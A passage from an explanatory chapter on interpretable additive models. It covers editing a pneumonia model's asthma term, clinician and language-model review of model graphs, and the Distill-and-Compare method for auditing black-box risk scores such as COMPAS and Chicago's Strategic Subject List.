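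A change in practice gives stronger evidence. If a hospital started treating high blood pressure at 160 instead of 175, a dip caused by treatment should move to 160, while one caused by the fitting method should stay where it was. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, would give even stronger evidence. But as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get cleaner data. Hospitals therefore often have to decide what to do about a suspicious curve before anyone knows what caused it.

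## Repairing a medical model and testing it with clinicians

An additive model is easy to change because each prediction is a sum of stored numbers. Editing the number for asthma changes every asthma patient's predicted log-odds by a known amount. Choosing the new number is hard because the records that produced the old one seldom contain evidence for a better one.

### Deleting, redrawing or constraining the asthma term

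In the EBM described earlier, asthma lowers the odds of death from pneumonia by 20%, a difference of −0.22 in log-odds. If one patient in ten has asthma, the centred term is −0.20 for patients with asthma and +0.02 for everyone else.

Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. Deleting it sets its contribution to zero for every patient, so a patient with asthma gets the same prediction as one without asthma whose other features are identical.

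Setting the asthma term to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference. In the earlier example, 16% of asthma patients and 11% of other patients would die with ordinary hospital care, so the correct difference in log-odds is ln(0.16/0.84) − ln(0.11/0.89), or +0.43. Deleting the term raises the prediction for asthma patients from 8.8% to about 11%, which is still five percentage points too low. Redrawing the term could remove the whole error, but only if someone knows that the risk with ordinary care is 16%.

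Another option is isotonic regression, which replaces the curve with the closest one that never falls, giving more weight to bins with more patients. The asthma term falls from +0.02 to −0.20, so the closest curve that never falls is flat at the weighted average, which centring has already set to zero. For a yes/no feature with the wrong sign, isotonic regression therefore has the same effect as deleting the term. For a continuous feature such as age, it removes the dips and keeps the rest of the curve.

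### Why deleting a term leaves the average alone

A centred term averages zero over the training patients, so removing it doesn't change their average log-odds. The model could have stored the same asthma effect as 0 for patients without asthma and −0.22 for patients with it, with an intercept 0.02 higher. Its predictions would be identical, but deleting the term would then raise the average by 0.02. This shift is small because few patients have asthma, but it could be large for a feature that most patients share.

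The rule is exact for log-odds but only approximate for probabilities. If a term adds 1 to the log-odds for half the patients and subtracts 1 for the other half, from a baseline of −2.11, their risks are 24.8% and 4.3%, which average 14.5%. Without the term, everyone's risk is 10.8%. The average predicted risk is therefore worth checking after a strong term is deleted, and the intercept may need adjusting. Deleting the asthma term shifts the average by only about 0.02 percentage points.

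Setting the asthma term to 0 for patients without asthma and +0.43 for patients with it raises the average log-odds by 0.04. Centring the term again would cancel this increase, but it would lower the prediction for everyone without asthma, and what was learned about asthma patients is no reason to do that.

### Why retraining can bring the effect back

Dropping the asthma column and retraining can be less thorough than deleting the asthma term, because features that correlate with asthma, such as wheezing, can absorb its effect. The count of ten diseases in the pneumonia data could even restore the effect in full, because the count minus the other nine diseases equals 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 for a patient without it. A retrained model could reproduce the missing term exactly by subtracting 0.22 for each disease in the count and adding 0.22 to each of the other nine terms. The fitting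 loop might recover only part of the effect, but there would no longer be a graph labelled "asthma" to show it.

Deleting the term from the finished model avoids this, because the other curves stay as they are. However, those curves and any heat map that includes asthma may already contain some of the asthma effect. A simple check is to add asthma to a patient's record, raise the disease count by one and see how the prediction changes.

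The 1990s team also considered two other ways of retraining. One was to leave asthma patients out of the training data, so that the model would treat them like similar patients without asthma. The other was to label all asthma patients as having died, as a stand-in for the intensive care they received. Caruana and colleagues note that this conflates receiving care with dying, and a model trained on those labels would predict death for almost every asthma patient.

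### Why a correct repair can lower test accuracy

Suppose the test set includes 1,000 asthma patients who received the usual intensive care, and 88 of them died. The original model predicts a risk of 8.8% for each, and a correctly repaired model predicts 16%. The average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, is 0.298 for the original model and 0.320 for the repaired one. If the same patients had received only ordinary care, 160 would have died, and the losses would be 0.466 for the original and 0.440 for the repaired model. The hospital needs to know the risk under ordinary care, which the repaired model predicts better, but the repaired model scores worse on the test set because the hospital only has outcomes for asthma patients who received intensive care.

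Running the model in a hospital with its predictions hidden from the doctors wouldn't solve this, because the doctors would still send asthma patients to intensive care. Evidence for the new value has to come from patients who received care similar to what the decision would lead to, such as people with asthma and pneumonia whom doctors treated at home. Doctors probably sent home the milder cases, so the comparison would also need to adjust for severity. Without such data, the new value is a clinical judgement.

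The same problem arises outside medicine. Mitchell and colleagues, who edited an EBM that finds signs of severe storms in satellite images, advise developers to weigh a possible loss of average accuracy against a lower risk of catastrophic errors.

### One model for the insurer, another for the doctor

The insurer mentioned earlier should keep the original model, which predicts 88 deaths among the 1,000 asthma patients under usual care. The repaired model predicts 160, almost twice as many as will occur. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the repaired model. A hospital that uses predictions for both purposes should keep both versions and label them clearly.

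The right edit also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill a child within hours if it is missed, so doctors may prefer a model that raises too many alarms. In prostate cancer screening, false alarms do more harm, so doctors might make the opposite edit to the same doubtful bump in a curve.

### Editing with a mouse

*Interpretability, Then What* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free tool for editing EBMs without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall throughout, level it with a neighbouring value or set it to zero. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected region or for a chosen group, such as women. It also shows how the patients affected by an edit differ from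 the rest.

A physician and three researchers used the tool on the pneumonia model during a video call. They set the asthma term to zero, replaced the jump at age 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, and removed the drop above 100. This last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they had loaded. It lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, because the model now wrongly classed two of the survivors as deaths. The tool also showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so these figures don't show how the edited model would perform on new patients.

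The team also edited a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who would be treated for sepsis. Its curve for body temperature had a peak at 96°F, which the physician could not explain, and a dip from 103 to 104°F, which might reflect doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician smoothed out both, arguing, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

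The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case, even though many such readings are probably measurement errors. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the loaded data had a systolic pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age, so there was little evidence to guide the edit. These edits are easy to justify, but a smoother curve isn't necessarily more accurate. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the edited model in a large hospital, which would be a better test than checking it against old records.

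They also had seven data scientists edit a loan model in sessions of about an hour. All seven gave the tool the top score for enjoyment, but they already worked with additive models, so their scores are weak evidence of how doctors would manage. Their disagreements are more informative. The model predicted that applicants with very little debt were less likely to repay, and five of the seven found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway. One did so as a matter of policy, not to correct an error, believing that a model should not punish people for having no debt.

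### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

Repair depends on clinicians understanding the graphs. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues tested this with 12 doctors at the University Hospital Münster in Germany (*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, 2020). Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were still in training. After a ten-minute video, each doctor studied four curves and four heat maps from a model of deaths in intensive care. Half of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

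The doctors read off values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of yes/no statements about the graphs correctly. They would have scored 50% on the statements by guessing, so if they guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. Specialists did best, at 89%, while doctors in training scored 78%. The doctors with a scientific background were the most confident but scored only 82%.

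The researchers also asked the doctors which graphs they would keep in the model, and the doctors hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.01. Some doctors kept most graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. To keep the task simple, the researchers had left out the error bars and the number of patients at each value. Including them might have improved agreement, because a doctor could have dismissed a strange bump based on five patients.

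### Four hours with a readmission model

Two years later, a team from the same hospital inspected a whole model. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used records of 15,589 intensive-care stays in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. In 5.7% of the stays, the patient returned to intensive or intermediate care or died within three days of leaving. An automatic search reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80 curves and added five heat maps.

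Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on four grounds for concern, then spent four hours reviewing the 85 graphs. They found problems in 33 and removed 18, including all five heat maps, which they could not interpret clinically. Five of the other 13 removed graphs concerned a blood-clotting test. Plots of the data showed that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019, so the old curves no longer applied. The team had not known that this change would affect the model, and its discovery is the study's best evidence for having clinicians review the graphs.

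The effect on accuracy depends on which model one compares with. The precision-recall area in this table summarises how many of the patients a model flags really do return, and random guessing would score roughly 0.06:

| Model | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| 80 curves and 5 heat maps | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.680 | 0.119 |
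| Ordinary boosted trees, all 1,423 features | 0.665 | 0.123 |

The model the clinicians had inspected performed better than the model with heat maps, but so did the model with all 80 curves and no heat maps. Removing 13 of those curves barely changed the AUC and slightly lowered the precision-recall area. All these differences are small compared with the variation between training periods, which was about 0.02 for most of the figures. The clinicians therefore probably lost little or no accuracy by removing the 13 doubtful curves.

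The team also retrained the model on the MIMIC-IV records from Boston and tested it there, with an AUC of 0.760. Because they retrained it, this tested their choice of features and not the curves they had inspected.

The team noted that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the algorithm more when a graph was hard to interpret. Both habits weaken this kind of review. They expected another team would have removed different curves, which fits the lack of agreement among the 12 doctors.

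### Language models as reviewers

An EBM's curve is a list of intervals and values, so a language model can read it as text. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave 31 graphs in this form to GPT-4. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 graphs, while the older GPT-3.5 read 3 values correctly and found the largest jump in 9 graphs. They also swapped the values for men and women in a model of Titanic survival. GPT-4 described the altered graph correctly and called the result counterintuitive, so it was not just repeating information about the disaster from its training.

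Finding medically suspicious curves is harder. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reviewed the pneumonia model and flagged falling risk at very high heart rates, sodium levels and creatinine levels, and impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein. But its summary of the six most surprising features omitted asthma and included the finding that risk falls as blood pressure rises, which a doctor would expect because low blood pressure is a danger sign in a severe infection. GPT-3.5 listed five "surprises" when asked about a pneumonia model it hadn't been shown.

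People can miss errors too. When asked about the risk for an 82-year-old, GPT-4 read the correct value from the age curve, +0.29, and converted it directly into a 57.2% chance of death. The researchers counted this as correct, but the calculation leaves out the baseline of −2.11. For a patient whose other contributions cancel out, the log-odds are −2.11 + 0.29 = −1.82, a risk of about 14%.

Newer language models are far more capable. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 models of stroke outcomes, eight of them EBMs. It could not see the curves, but it could choose inputs and run code to analyse the predictions. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models: a group with its risk set too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step. The prompt named these three types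 of problem. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68. A script written to look for the three types found all 24 flaws.

All three failures came from one model, which had the weakest reversed effect, 0.29 in log-odds. The asthma effect is even weaker, at 0.22, so an audit that scores well on large planted errors could still miss it.

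GPT-6 Astra also raised many minor issues, an average of 22.5 per run for the EBMs, whose curves consist of steps. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real steps smaller than the 0.25 threshold, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each report before a person reads it.

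### True findings that look like errors

Experts can't learn anything new from a model if they delete whatever contradicts their expectations. The readmission team expected risk to keep rising as hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) fell, so they removed a curve that showed higher risk at 25 to 28% than just below that range. But doctors give transfusions to patients with low hematocrit, so the pattern could be real and could help doctors learn when transfusions work.

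Most surprising patterns are probably less valuable than that. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight stroke models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. The researchers also tested 17 established relationships for comparison, and all of them held. Some of the unexpected relationships that did not hold may be real but too weak to confirm in about 7,600 patients. Even so, a surprising pattern should reappear in new patients before anyone treats it as a discovery.

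That test can detect noise but not treatment effects. The asthma pattern would reappear in any hospital that sends asthma patients straight to intensive care, so passing the test is no reason to keep the pattern in a model used to decide on admission. Judging the pattern requires records of the care each patient received.

GAM Changer has safeguards against careless editing. It saves a snapshot and a note for every edit, lets users undo any of them, and requires a final review before saving the model. One of the data scientists worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", but also valued the edit log as a record for auditors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features can't stop someone from deliberately building in a bias, and they call for guidelines on editing.

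The studies of doctors suggest further precautions. Reviewers can agree on their criteria before they see any graphs, as the readmission team did, and judge each graph separately before comparing answers. The hospital can also keep the unedited model, run both versions on new patients and examine the cases where they lead to different decisions. For asthma, these would be patients who would be sent home under the original model but admitted under the edited one. Their outcomes in hospital still wouldn't show how they would have fared at home, so reviewers should log the reason for the edit as a hypothesis, along with the evidence that would lead them to revise it.

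## Auditing a black-box score by distillation and comparison

A hospital that owns a readable model can find the asthma term and change it, but someone checking a commercial risk score usually can't see the formula and often can't submit made-up cases to see how the score changes. Distill-and-Compare needs only a file of past features, scores and outcomes. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) presented the first version of the method, and a revised version followed in 2018.

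Distill-and-Compare uses both the scores and the outcomes, while two simpler approaches each use only one. The first is to recover the scoring formula from the features and scores. Even if this succeeds, it doesn't show whether people with high scores really are at higher risk. The second is to train a model on the outcomes, remove a protected feature, retrain and see what changes. This doesn't use the scores, and the auditor has to guess in advance which feature matters.

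### The steps

1. Keep only the features available when the company issued the score. A missed payment helps predict whether a borrower will default, but a score issued before the loan began could not have used it.
2. Check whether the log-odds of the outcome rise in a straight line with the score. If they don't, transform the score so that they do.
3. Train a boosted-tree additive model to predict the score. This is the mimic model.
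4. Train another on the actual outcomes, with the same people, features and settings. This is the outcome model.
5. At each value of each feature, subtract the outcome model's contribution from the mimic model's.
6. Calculate an interval for each difference and look for intervals that exclude zero.
7. Test whether the file lacks an important feature that the score depends on.

A positive difference for a group means that membership raises the score by more than the outcomes support, given the other features. This does not by itself show that the score is unfair. The file doesn't have to cover the people whose records the company used to build the score, and it can include features the company never used.

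### Converting the score to log-odds

The outcome model's curves are in log-odds, while the mimic model's are in points on the company's scale, which might be 1 to 10 or 0 to 500. To make them comparable, the 2017 version standardised each curve by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the units, but it also removes the size of the effect. If a feature has only two values, such as male and female, its standardised curve is always −1 and +1 or the reverse. An audit could then reveal that a score had the effect of sex backwards, but not that the effect was five times too strong.

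The revised version uses the outcomes to put the score on the log-odds scale. The auditor groups people by score, finds the share in each group who had the outcome, and converts the shares to log-odds. Here are two invented scores for predicting reoffending:

| Score | Reoffended (score A) | Log-odds | Reoffended (score B) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | −1.39 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 5 | 35% | −0.62 | 22% | −1.27 |
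| 8 | 54% | +0.16 | 54% | +0.16 |

With score A, the log-odds rise by about 0.26 per point throughout the scale. The auditor can train the mimic model on the raw score and multiply its curves by 0.26, so a contribution of half a point becomes 0.13 in log-odds. With score B, the first three points add 0.12 and the next three add 1.43, so no single multiplier works. The auditor has to stretch the upper part of the scale and compress the lower part before training the mimic model. Tan and colleagues found that a straight line fit well for COMPAS and for the New York police data described below. The scores from Lending Club and the Chicago police needed a transformation, so they fitted a curve that preserves the order of the scores.

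Without this step, even a perfect score can look biased. Suppose the log-odds of default are −2 for a borrower with neither of two risk factors, and each factor adds 1. The risk is then 12% with neither factor, 27% with one and 50% with both. If a lender reports these percentages as its score, the first factor adds 15 points for a borrower without the second and 23 points for a borrower with it. An additive model of the percentages would need a heat map for the two factors, while the outcome model wouldn't, so the two models would differ even though the score is right about every borrower.

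The conversion also hides some faults. If a score overstates everyone's risk by the same amount, matching the score to the outcomes removes that error. The audit can therefore show that a score gets people's relative risks wrong, but not that it is too high overall.

Noise in the score is more likely to mislead an auditor. Suppose half of the variation in a score reflects a person's true log-odds and the other half comes from something irrelevant, such as a questionnaire answer unrelated to reoffending. One extra point then corresponds to only about half the rise in log-odds that it would without the noise. Converting the score to log-odds therefore roughly halves every contribution in the mimic model, so the score appears to give too little weight to every feature, including age and prior arrests. An auditor who finds all the mimic curves flatter by a similar factor should suspect noise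 before concluding that the score is biased on any one feature.

### Training two comparable models

Both models come from the fitting loop described earlier, but they minimise different errors. For the mimic model, it is the average squared error over the T people in the training data:

(1/T) Σ (Sₜ − Ŝₜ)²

Here Sₜ is a person's score, after any transformation, and Ŝₜ is the model's prediction of it. The outcome Oₜ is 1 or 0, so the outcome model predicts a probability pₜ and minimises the log loss, another name for cross-entropy:

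−(1/T) Σ [Oₜ ln pₜ + (1 − Oₜ) ln(1 − pₜ)]

The mimic model and the outcome model should differ only in what they predict, because any other difference between them could show up as a difference between the score and the outcomes. If they were trained on defendants from different years, a gap between their curves might only reflect who came before the courts. They should also use the same algorithm. On the COMPAS data, an ordinary EBM and a greedy one predict reoffending about equally well but give race quite different effects, so using one for the mimic model and the other for the outcome model could produce a racial difference that comes only from the algorithms. The auditor should also use the same pairwise terms in both models and purify them with the same weights, since either choice can move part of the effect of race between a curve and a heat map.

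Even then, the two targets carry different amounts of information. For a group of 100 people with a 10% risk, estimating the log-odds from the outcomes alone gives a standard error of about 0.33. If the mimic model is typically wrong by two points, the standard error of the group's average score is 0.2 points, or about 0.05 in log-odds at 0.26 per point. For small groups, most of the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from the outcome model. That model is also likely to stop training sooner, because yes/no outcomes are noisy, and stopping early leaves the curves for rare values too close to zero. This bias may explain part of a small group's gap, and the interval doesn't account for it because it occurs in every bag.

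### Why the audit includes race

Companies often leave race out of a score and present this as a safeguard. The auditor still includes race in both models, because otherwise any racial difference in the scores would spread over the curves of correlated features, such as income and education, where it is much harder to see.

When race is included as an input, the mimic model's race curve shows whether people of different races who are alike on the other recorded features get different scores on average. A flat curve means they don't, within the limits of an additive model. A curve that isn't flat doesn't prove that the formula contains race, since the score may depend on something that is correlated with race but missing from the data. The outcome model's race curve shows whether the outcomes differ in the same way.

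The method also produces a pair of curves for every other feature, so an auditor examining race may notice a problem with age. Tan and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage over audits that begin with one or two suspect features.

### An interval for the difference

Two models trained on finite data will never have identical curves, so the auditor needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. Write m for the mimic model's contribution at one value of a feature and o for the outcome model's. The 95% interval for the difference is

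(m − o) ± 1.96 × √(Var(m) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(m, o))

The covariance arises because both models train on the same samples. If a sample contains unusually high-risk young people, both age curves may rise, and the shared rise cancels when the auditor subtracts one curve from the other.

The variances come from two levels of resampling, a method called the bootstrap of little bags:

1. Set aside a random 15% of the people as a test set and keep the other 85%.
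2. Split the 85% at random into a training set (70% of everyone) and a validation set (15%), and train both models.
3. Repeat step 2 L times with new splits and average each contribution. This gives one average per model for this outer sample.
4. Go back to step 1 and repeat the whole process K times.

If h̄ₖ is a contribution's average in outer sample k and h̄ is its average over all of them, the variance is

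Var(h) = (1/K) Σ (h̄ₖ − h̄)²

The covariance uses the same averages, multiplying the mimic model's deviation in each outer sample by the outcome model's.

Suppose that membership in a group contributes 0.30 to the mimic model and 0.10 to the outcome model, both in log-odds. The variances of these contributions are 0.0016 and 0.0025, and their covariance is 0.0010. The variance of the difference is 0.0016 + 0.0025 − 0.0020 = 0.0021, which gives a standard error of 0.046. The interval for the difference is 0.20 ± 0.09. Since e^0.20 is 1.22, the mimic model's group contribution implies odds 22% higher than the outcome model's does, with an interval from 12% to 34%. If the auditor had resampled separately for each model, the covariance would be zero and the margin would grow to 0.13.

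### How far to trust the interval

Tan and colleagues describe their variance estimate as conservative, meaning that it overstates the true uncertainty. This is expected because each average h̄ₖ still contains some noise from the random inner splits, and the formula counts that noise as variation between outer samples. Other users of the method remove this noise. *Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effect Estimation for Longitudinal Data with High-Dimensional Confounding* (2025), for instance, subtracts the variance within bags from the total.

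But the overlap between the outer samples shrinks the estimate, probably by more than the inner noise inflates it. *Generalized Random Forests* (2016), which Tan and colleagues cite for the consistency of their estimate, motivates little bags using random halves of the data. For a simple average, the spread among random halves equals the true standard error, but the spread among 85% samples is only 0.42 times that, the same as with an EBM's overlapping bags. The leftover inner noise raises this factor to 0.48 with five inner splits and 0.65 with one, so the estimate is still too small.

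If the factor for a boosted curve is also near 0.42, the interval in the invented example should be 0.20 ± 0.21, which includes zero. Theory is little help here because the result in *Generalized Random Forests* is about forests, and Fang and colleagues point out that the standard EBM has no comparable theory. An auditor could use half the data for each outer sample, then test the intervals on simulated scores with no bias, where about 5% should exclude zero.

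Like an EBM's error bars, the intervals are also pointwise. Each covers one point on one curve, and an audit may examine hundreds of points. With 100 independent comparisons and a perfectly fair score, about five intervals will still exclude zero. Tan and colleagues note that a larger multiplier than 1.96 can correct for this. The simplest correction for 100 comparisons uses 3.48, which widens the example interval to 0.20 ± 0.16. This correction is too strict when neighbouring points on a curve move together, as they usually do. An auditor can instead choose a few comparisons before looking at the data, such as the differences for each racial group, and treat any other differences as tentative until they are checked on new cases.

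### A score with known weights

Tan and colleagues tried their method on two scores whose ingredients were public. The first comes from research on New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police briefly detained people they suspected of a crime. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied stops for suspected possession of a weapon and looked for a rule that officers could apply in their heads. They fitted a logistic regression to 18 circumstances that officers record, together with the precinct and type of location, and did not allow any circumstance to lower the risk. Only five of the 18 kept a positive weight, and rounding reduced these to three:

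| Circumstance | Fitted weight | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an object that looked suspicious | 2.6 | 3 |
| Signs of a crime that the officer saw or heard | 0.8 | 1 |
| A bulge that looked suspicious | 0.6 | 1 |
| A link to an investigation already under way | 0.1 | 0 |
| A report from a witness | 0.1 | 0 |

An officer would add up the points and stop the person only if the total reached a threshold for that area. Goel and colleagues estimated that officers following this rule would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops.

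Tan and colleagues calculated the total, which runs from 0 to 5, for 126,457 stops and trained a mimic model on it. The model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with an RMSE of zero to two decimal places. Ordinary linear regression recovered the total just as well. This is a useful test of the software, but an easy one, because the total is an exact sum of variables that are all in the data. The total also leaves out the precinct and location terms of the original rule, which Goel and colleagues had moved into the thresholds.

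### A score with known inputs

The second score was one that the police really used. From 2012, the Chicago Police Department ranked people with an arrest record by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* is a public file of these scores, without names, on a scale from 0 to 500. According to the city, the formula used eight attributes:

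- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- arrests for narcotics
- gang affiliation
- the trend in recent criminal activity

The file also contains fields that the formula did not use, including race and sex. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the same eight attributes for this version of the score.

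Tan and colleagues trained their mimic model on 16 features, eight that the formula used and eight that it did not. The model gave weight to the first eight and none to the others. This is harder than the New York check because some of the eight matter very little, and the model had to distinguish them from features with no role at all. Posadas (2017) found in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* that age alone accounts for about 89% of the variance in the scores. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) describes a linear regression on the same file, in which the score fell by about 40 points per decade of age and gang affiliation had barely any effect.

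The shape of the formula was less of a challenge, since the Times found that its linear regression predicted the scores very accurately. In Tan and colleagues' tests, linear regression had an RMSE of 17.4 points and the mimic model 17.2. Adding pairwise terms to the mimic model reduced its RMSE to 16.5, and a random forest reached 14.0. The forest's squared error is about a third lower than that of the mimic model without pairs, so the score must contain some interactions that the curves don't show.

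Both checks show that the mimic model can identify the inputs to a fairly simple score when the file contains them, but they don't test the outcome model, the subtraction or the intervals. Testing those would require a score with a planted bias. One could fit a model to real outcomes, use its predictions as the score, add 0.2 in log-odds for one group, and count how often the audit finds the difference. Running the same test with nothing added would show how often the audit raises a false alarm.

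### Did the Chicago file contain everything?

The published list of attributes may be incomplete. Miles Wernick, the engineering professor who designed the score, told South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, that the calculation had two steps. The first used the person's own record and gave recent incidents more weight. The second adjusted the result using the scores of people arrested with that person. The newspaper asked about a teenager with the maximum score of 500, who had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten, but had never been shot or arrested for violence. Wernick looked up the case and explained that relatively many of the people arrested with the teenager had been involved in shootings. The public file doesn't record who was arrested with whom, or how each person's incidents were spread over the four years.

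Other accounts differ. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, this version no longer included the number of times someone had been arrested with a person involved in a shooting. Posadas also thought the department had dropped this variable. The RAND Corporation evaluated the programme, and Hollywood's RAND slides, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, describe an adjustment like Wernick's but place it in the model that replaced this one. The accounts are consistent if arrest links were no longer an input and were used only to correct the scores afterwards. In that case, the formula depended on information that no mimic model could have recovered from the file.

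### Testing for missing features

Suppose a company asks defendants whether they have a job, and the auditor's data don't include the answer. Unemployed defendants will tend to have higher scores than the mimic model predicts. If unemployment also makes reoffending more likely, they will reoffend more often than the outcome model predicts. Both models then tend to err in the same direction for the same people.

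Tan and colleagues therefore subtract each model's predictions from the true values and correlate the two sets of errors. They use Pearson's correlation and two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's. If the 95% interval includes zero, they conclude that the file is unlikely to lack a key feature that both affects the score and predicts the outcome. For COMPAS, Pearson's correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, which suggests a missing feature. For the other three scores, including Chicago's, no interval went above 0.03.

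Statisticians use the same idea to test whether two quantities are still related once other variables are known. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) extends it from linear regression to more flexible models. In an audit, the two quantities are the score and the outcome, and the other variables are the features in the file.

A small correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If a single missing feature, unrelated to the recorded ones, causes all the shared error, the correlation is

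√(share of the mimic model's squared error × share of the outcome model's squared error)

where each share is the part due to the missing feature. The second share is nearly always small, because most of the error in predicting a yes/no outcome is luck. Suppose the missing feature divides people into two equal groups, of whom 40% and 60% reoffend. It explains 0.01 of a total variance of 0.25, or 4%. If it also causes half of the mimic model's squared error, the correlation is √(0.5 × 0.04), or only 0.14.

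The limit is much lower for rare outcomes. The New York Times counted about 2,250 people, roughly 0.55% of the almost 400,000 on the Chicago list, whose latest involvement in a shooting or murder was in 2016. If a missing feature split the list into halves with risks of 0.3% and 0.8%, the risk in one half would be more than double the risk in the other. But even if that feature caused half of the mimic model's squared error, the correlation would be just 0.024. The near-zero result for Chicago is therefore compatible with Wernick's account.

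An auditor can find out how large a correlation to expect from a missing feature by deliberately removing one. For the Chicago file, this would mean removing the number of times each person was shot, retraining both models and measuring the correlation again. If the correlation hardly changes, the test can't detect missing features of that importance in these data.

### What the test cannot detect

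The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't help predict the outcome. Suppose a score adds two points for living in a certain district, although residents are no more likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. The mimic model will predict scores that are too low for these residents, but the outcome model's errors for them will average zero, so the two models' errors will be uncorrelated. In a fairness audit this may be the worst kind of missing feature, because it raises some people's scores without making the score more accurate.

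Comparing the curves may still reveal that the score depends on the district. Suppose living there adds two points, and 60% of one racial group and 10% of another live there. The first group's scores will then be one point higher on average for this reason alone, and this difference will appear in the mimic model's race curve but not in the outcome model's. If residents are no different from other people on any recorded feature, the curves won't show the district's effect, and the only sign of it will be that the mimic model predicts the scores less well.

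Opposite effects can also cancel out. A missing feature might raise everyone's score but be associated with higher risk among men and lower risk among women. The errors would then correlate positively for men and negatively for women, and the overall correlation could be zero. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) describes this as a general limit of tests that average the product of two errors. Computing the correlation separately for men and women would reveal both effects in this case, and some newer tests weight the errors by the recorded features for the same purpose.

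### False alarms

Ordinary noise shouldn't trigger the test. Luck plays a part in who reoffends, and a company may round its scores, but the rounding has nothing to do with the luck, so the errors they cause are uncorrelated. This holds even though both models train on the same people. Faults that the two models share are different, and at least four things can produce a correlation when the score uses no extra feature:

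- Both the score and the outcome may depend on an interaction that the additive models leave out. If young people with many prior arrests have higher scores and reoffend more often than the curves predict, both models will be wrong about the same people. Repeating the test with random forests, which can represent interactions, should make this correlation shrink.
- The auditor's file may contain mistakes that the company's records don't. If it lists two prior arrests for someone who has had five, both models will probably predict too low. The file then has the right feature with the wrong values.
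- Rank correlations can respond to the shape of the errors. When an outcome is rare, almost everyone's error is simply minus the predicted risk, so ranking people by error mostly ranks them by predicted risk. If the mimic model's errors are lopsided for high-risk people, perhaps because the scale has a maximum, a rank correlation can appear when the ordinary one is zero.
- The score may influence the outcome. Police might watch people with high scores more closely and so arrest them more often, or a judge might detain them, which leaves them less opportunity to reoffend.

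This last problem is hard to correct because the effect can be positive or negative. Closer policing adds a positive correlation that looks like a missing feature, while detention adds a negative one that can hide a real missing feature. In Chicago, a high score could lead to a police visit, with an offer of social services and a warning of harsher charges. To rule out such effects, an auditor would need outcomes for people whose scores no official had seen.

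## What the COMPAS and Lending Club audits found, and the objections

Tan and colleagues also audited the COMPAS score for criminal defendants and Lending Club's loan ratings, without knowing the formula or inputs for either. Northpointe, a company that now trades as equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1996. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The software calculates a raw score from the answers, then converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 based on how the local population scores. Numbers from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

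### The ProPublica records

The records come from the American news organisation ProPublica, which investigated COMPAS for racial bias in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters built the file. Through a public records request, they obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release. They looked up each person's court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors.

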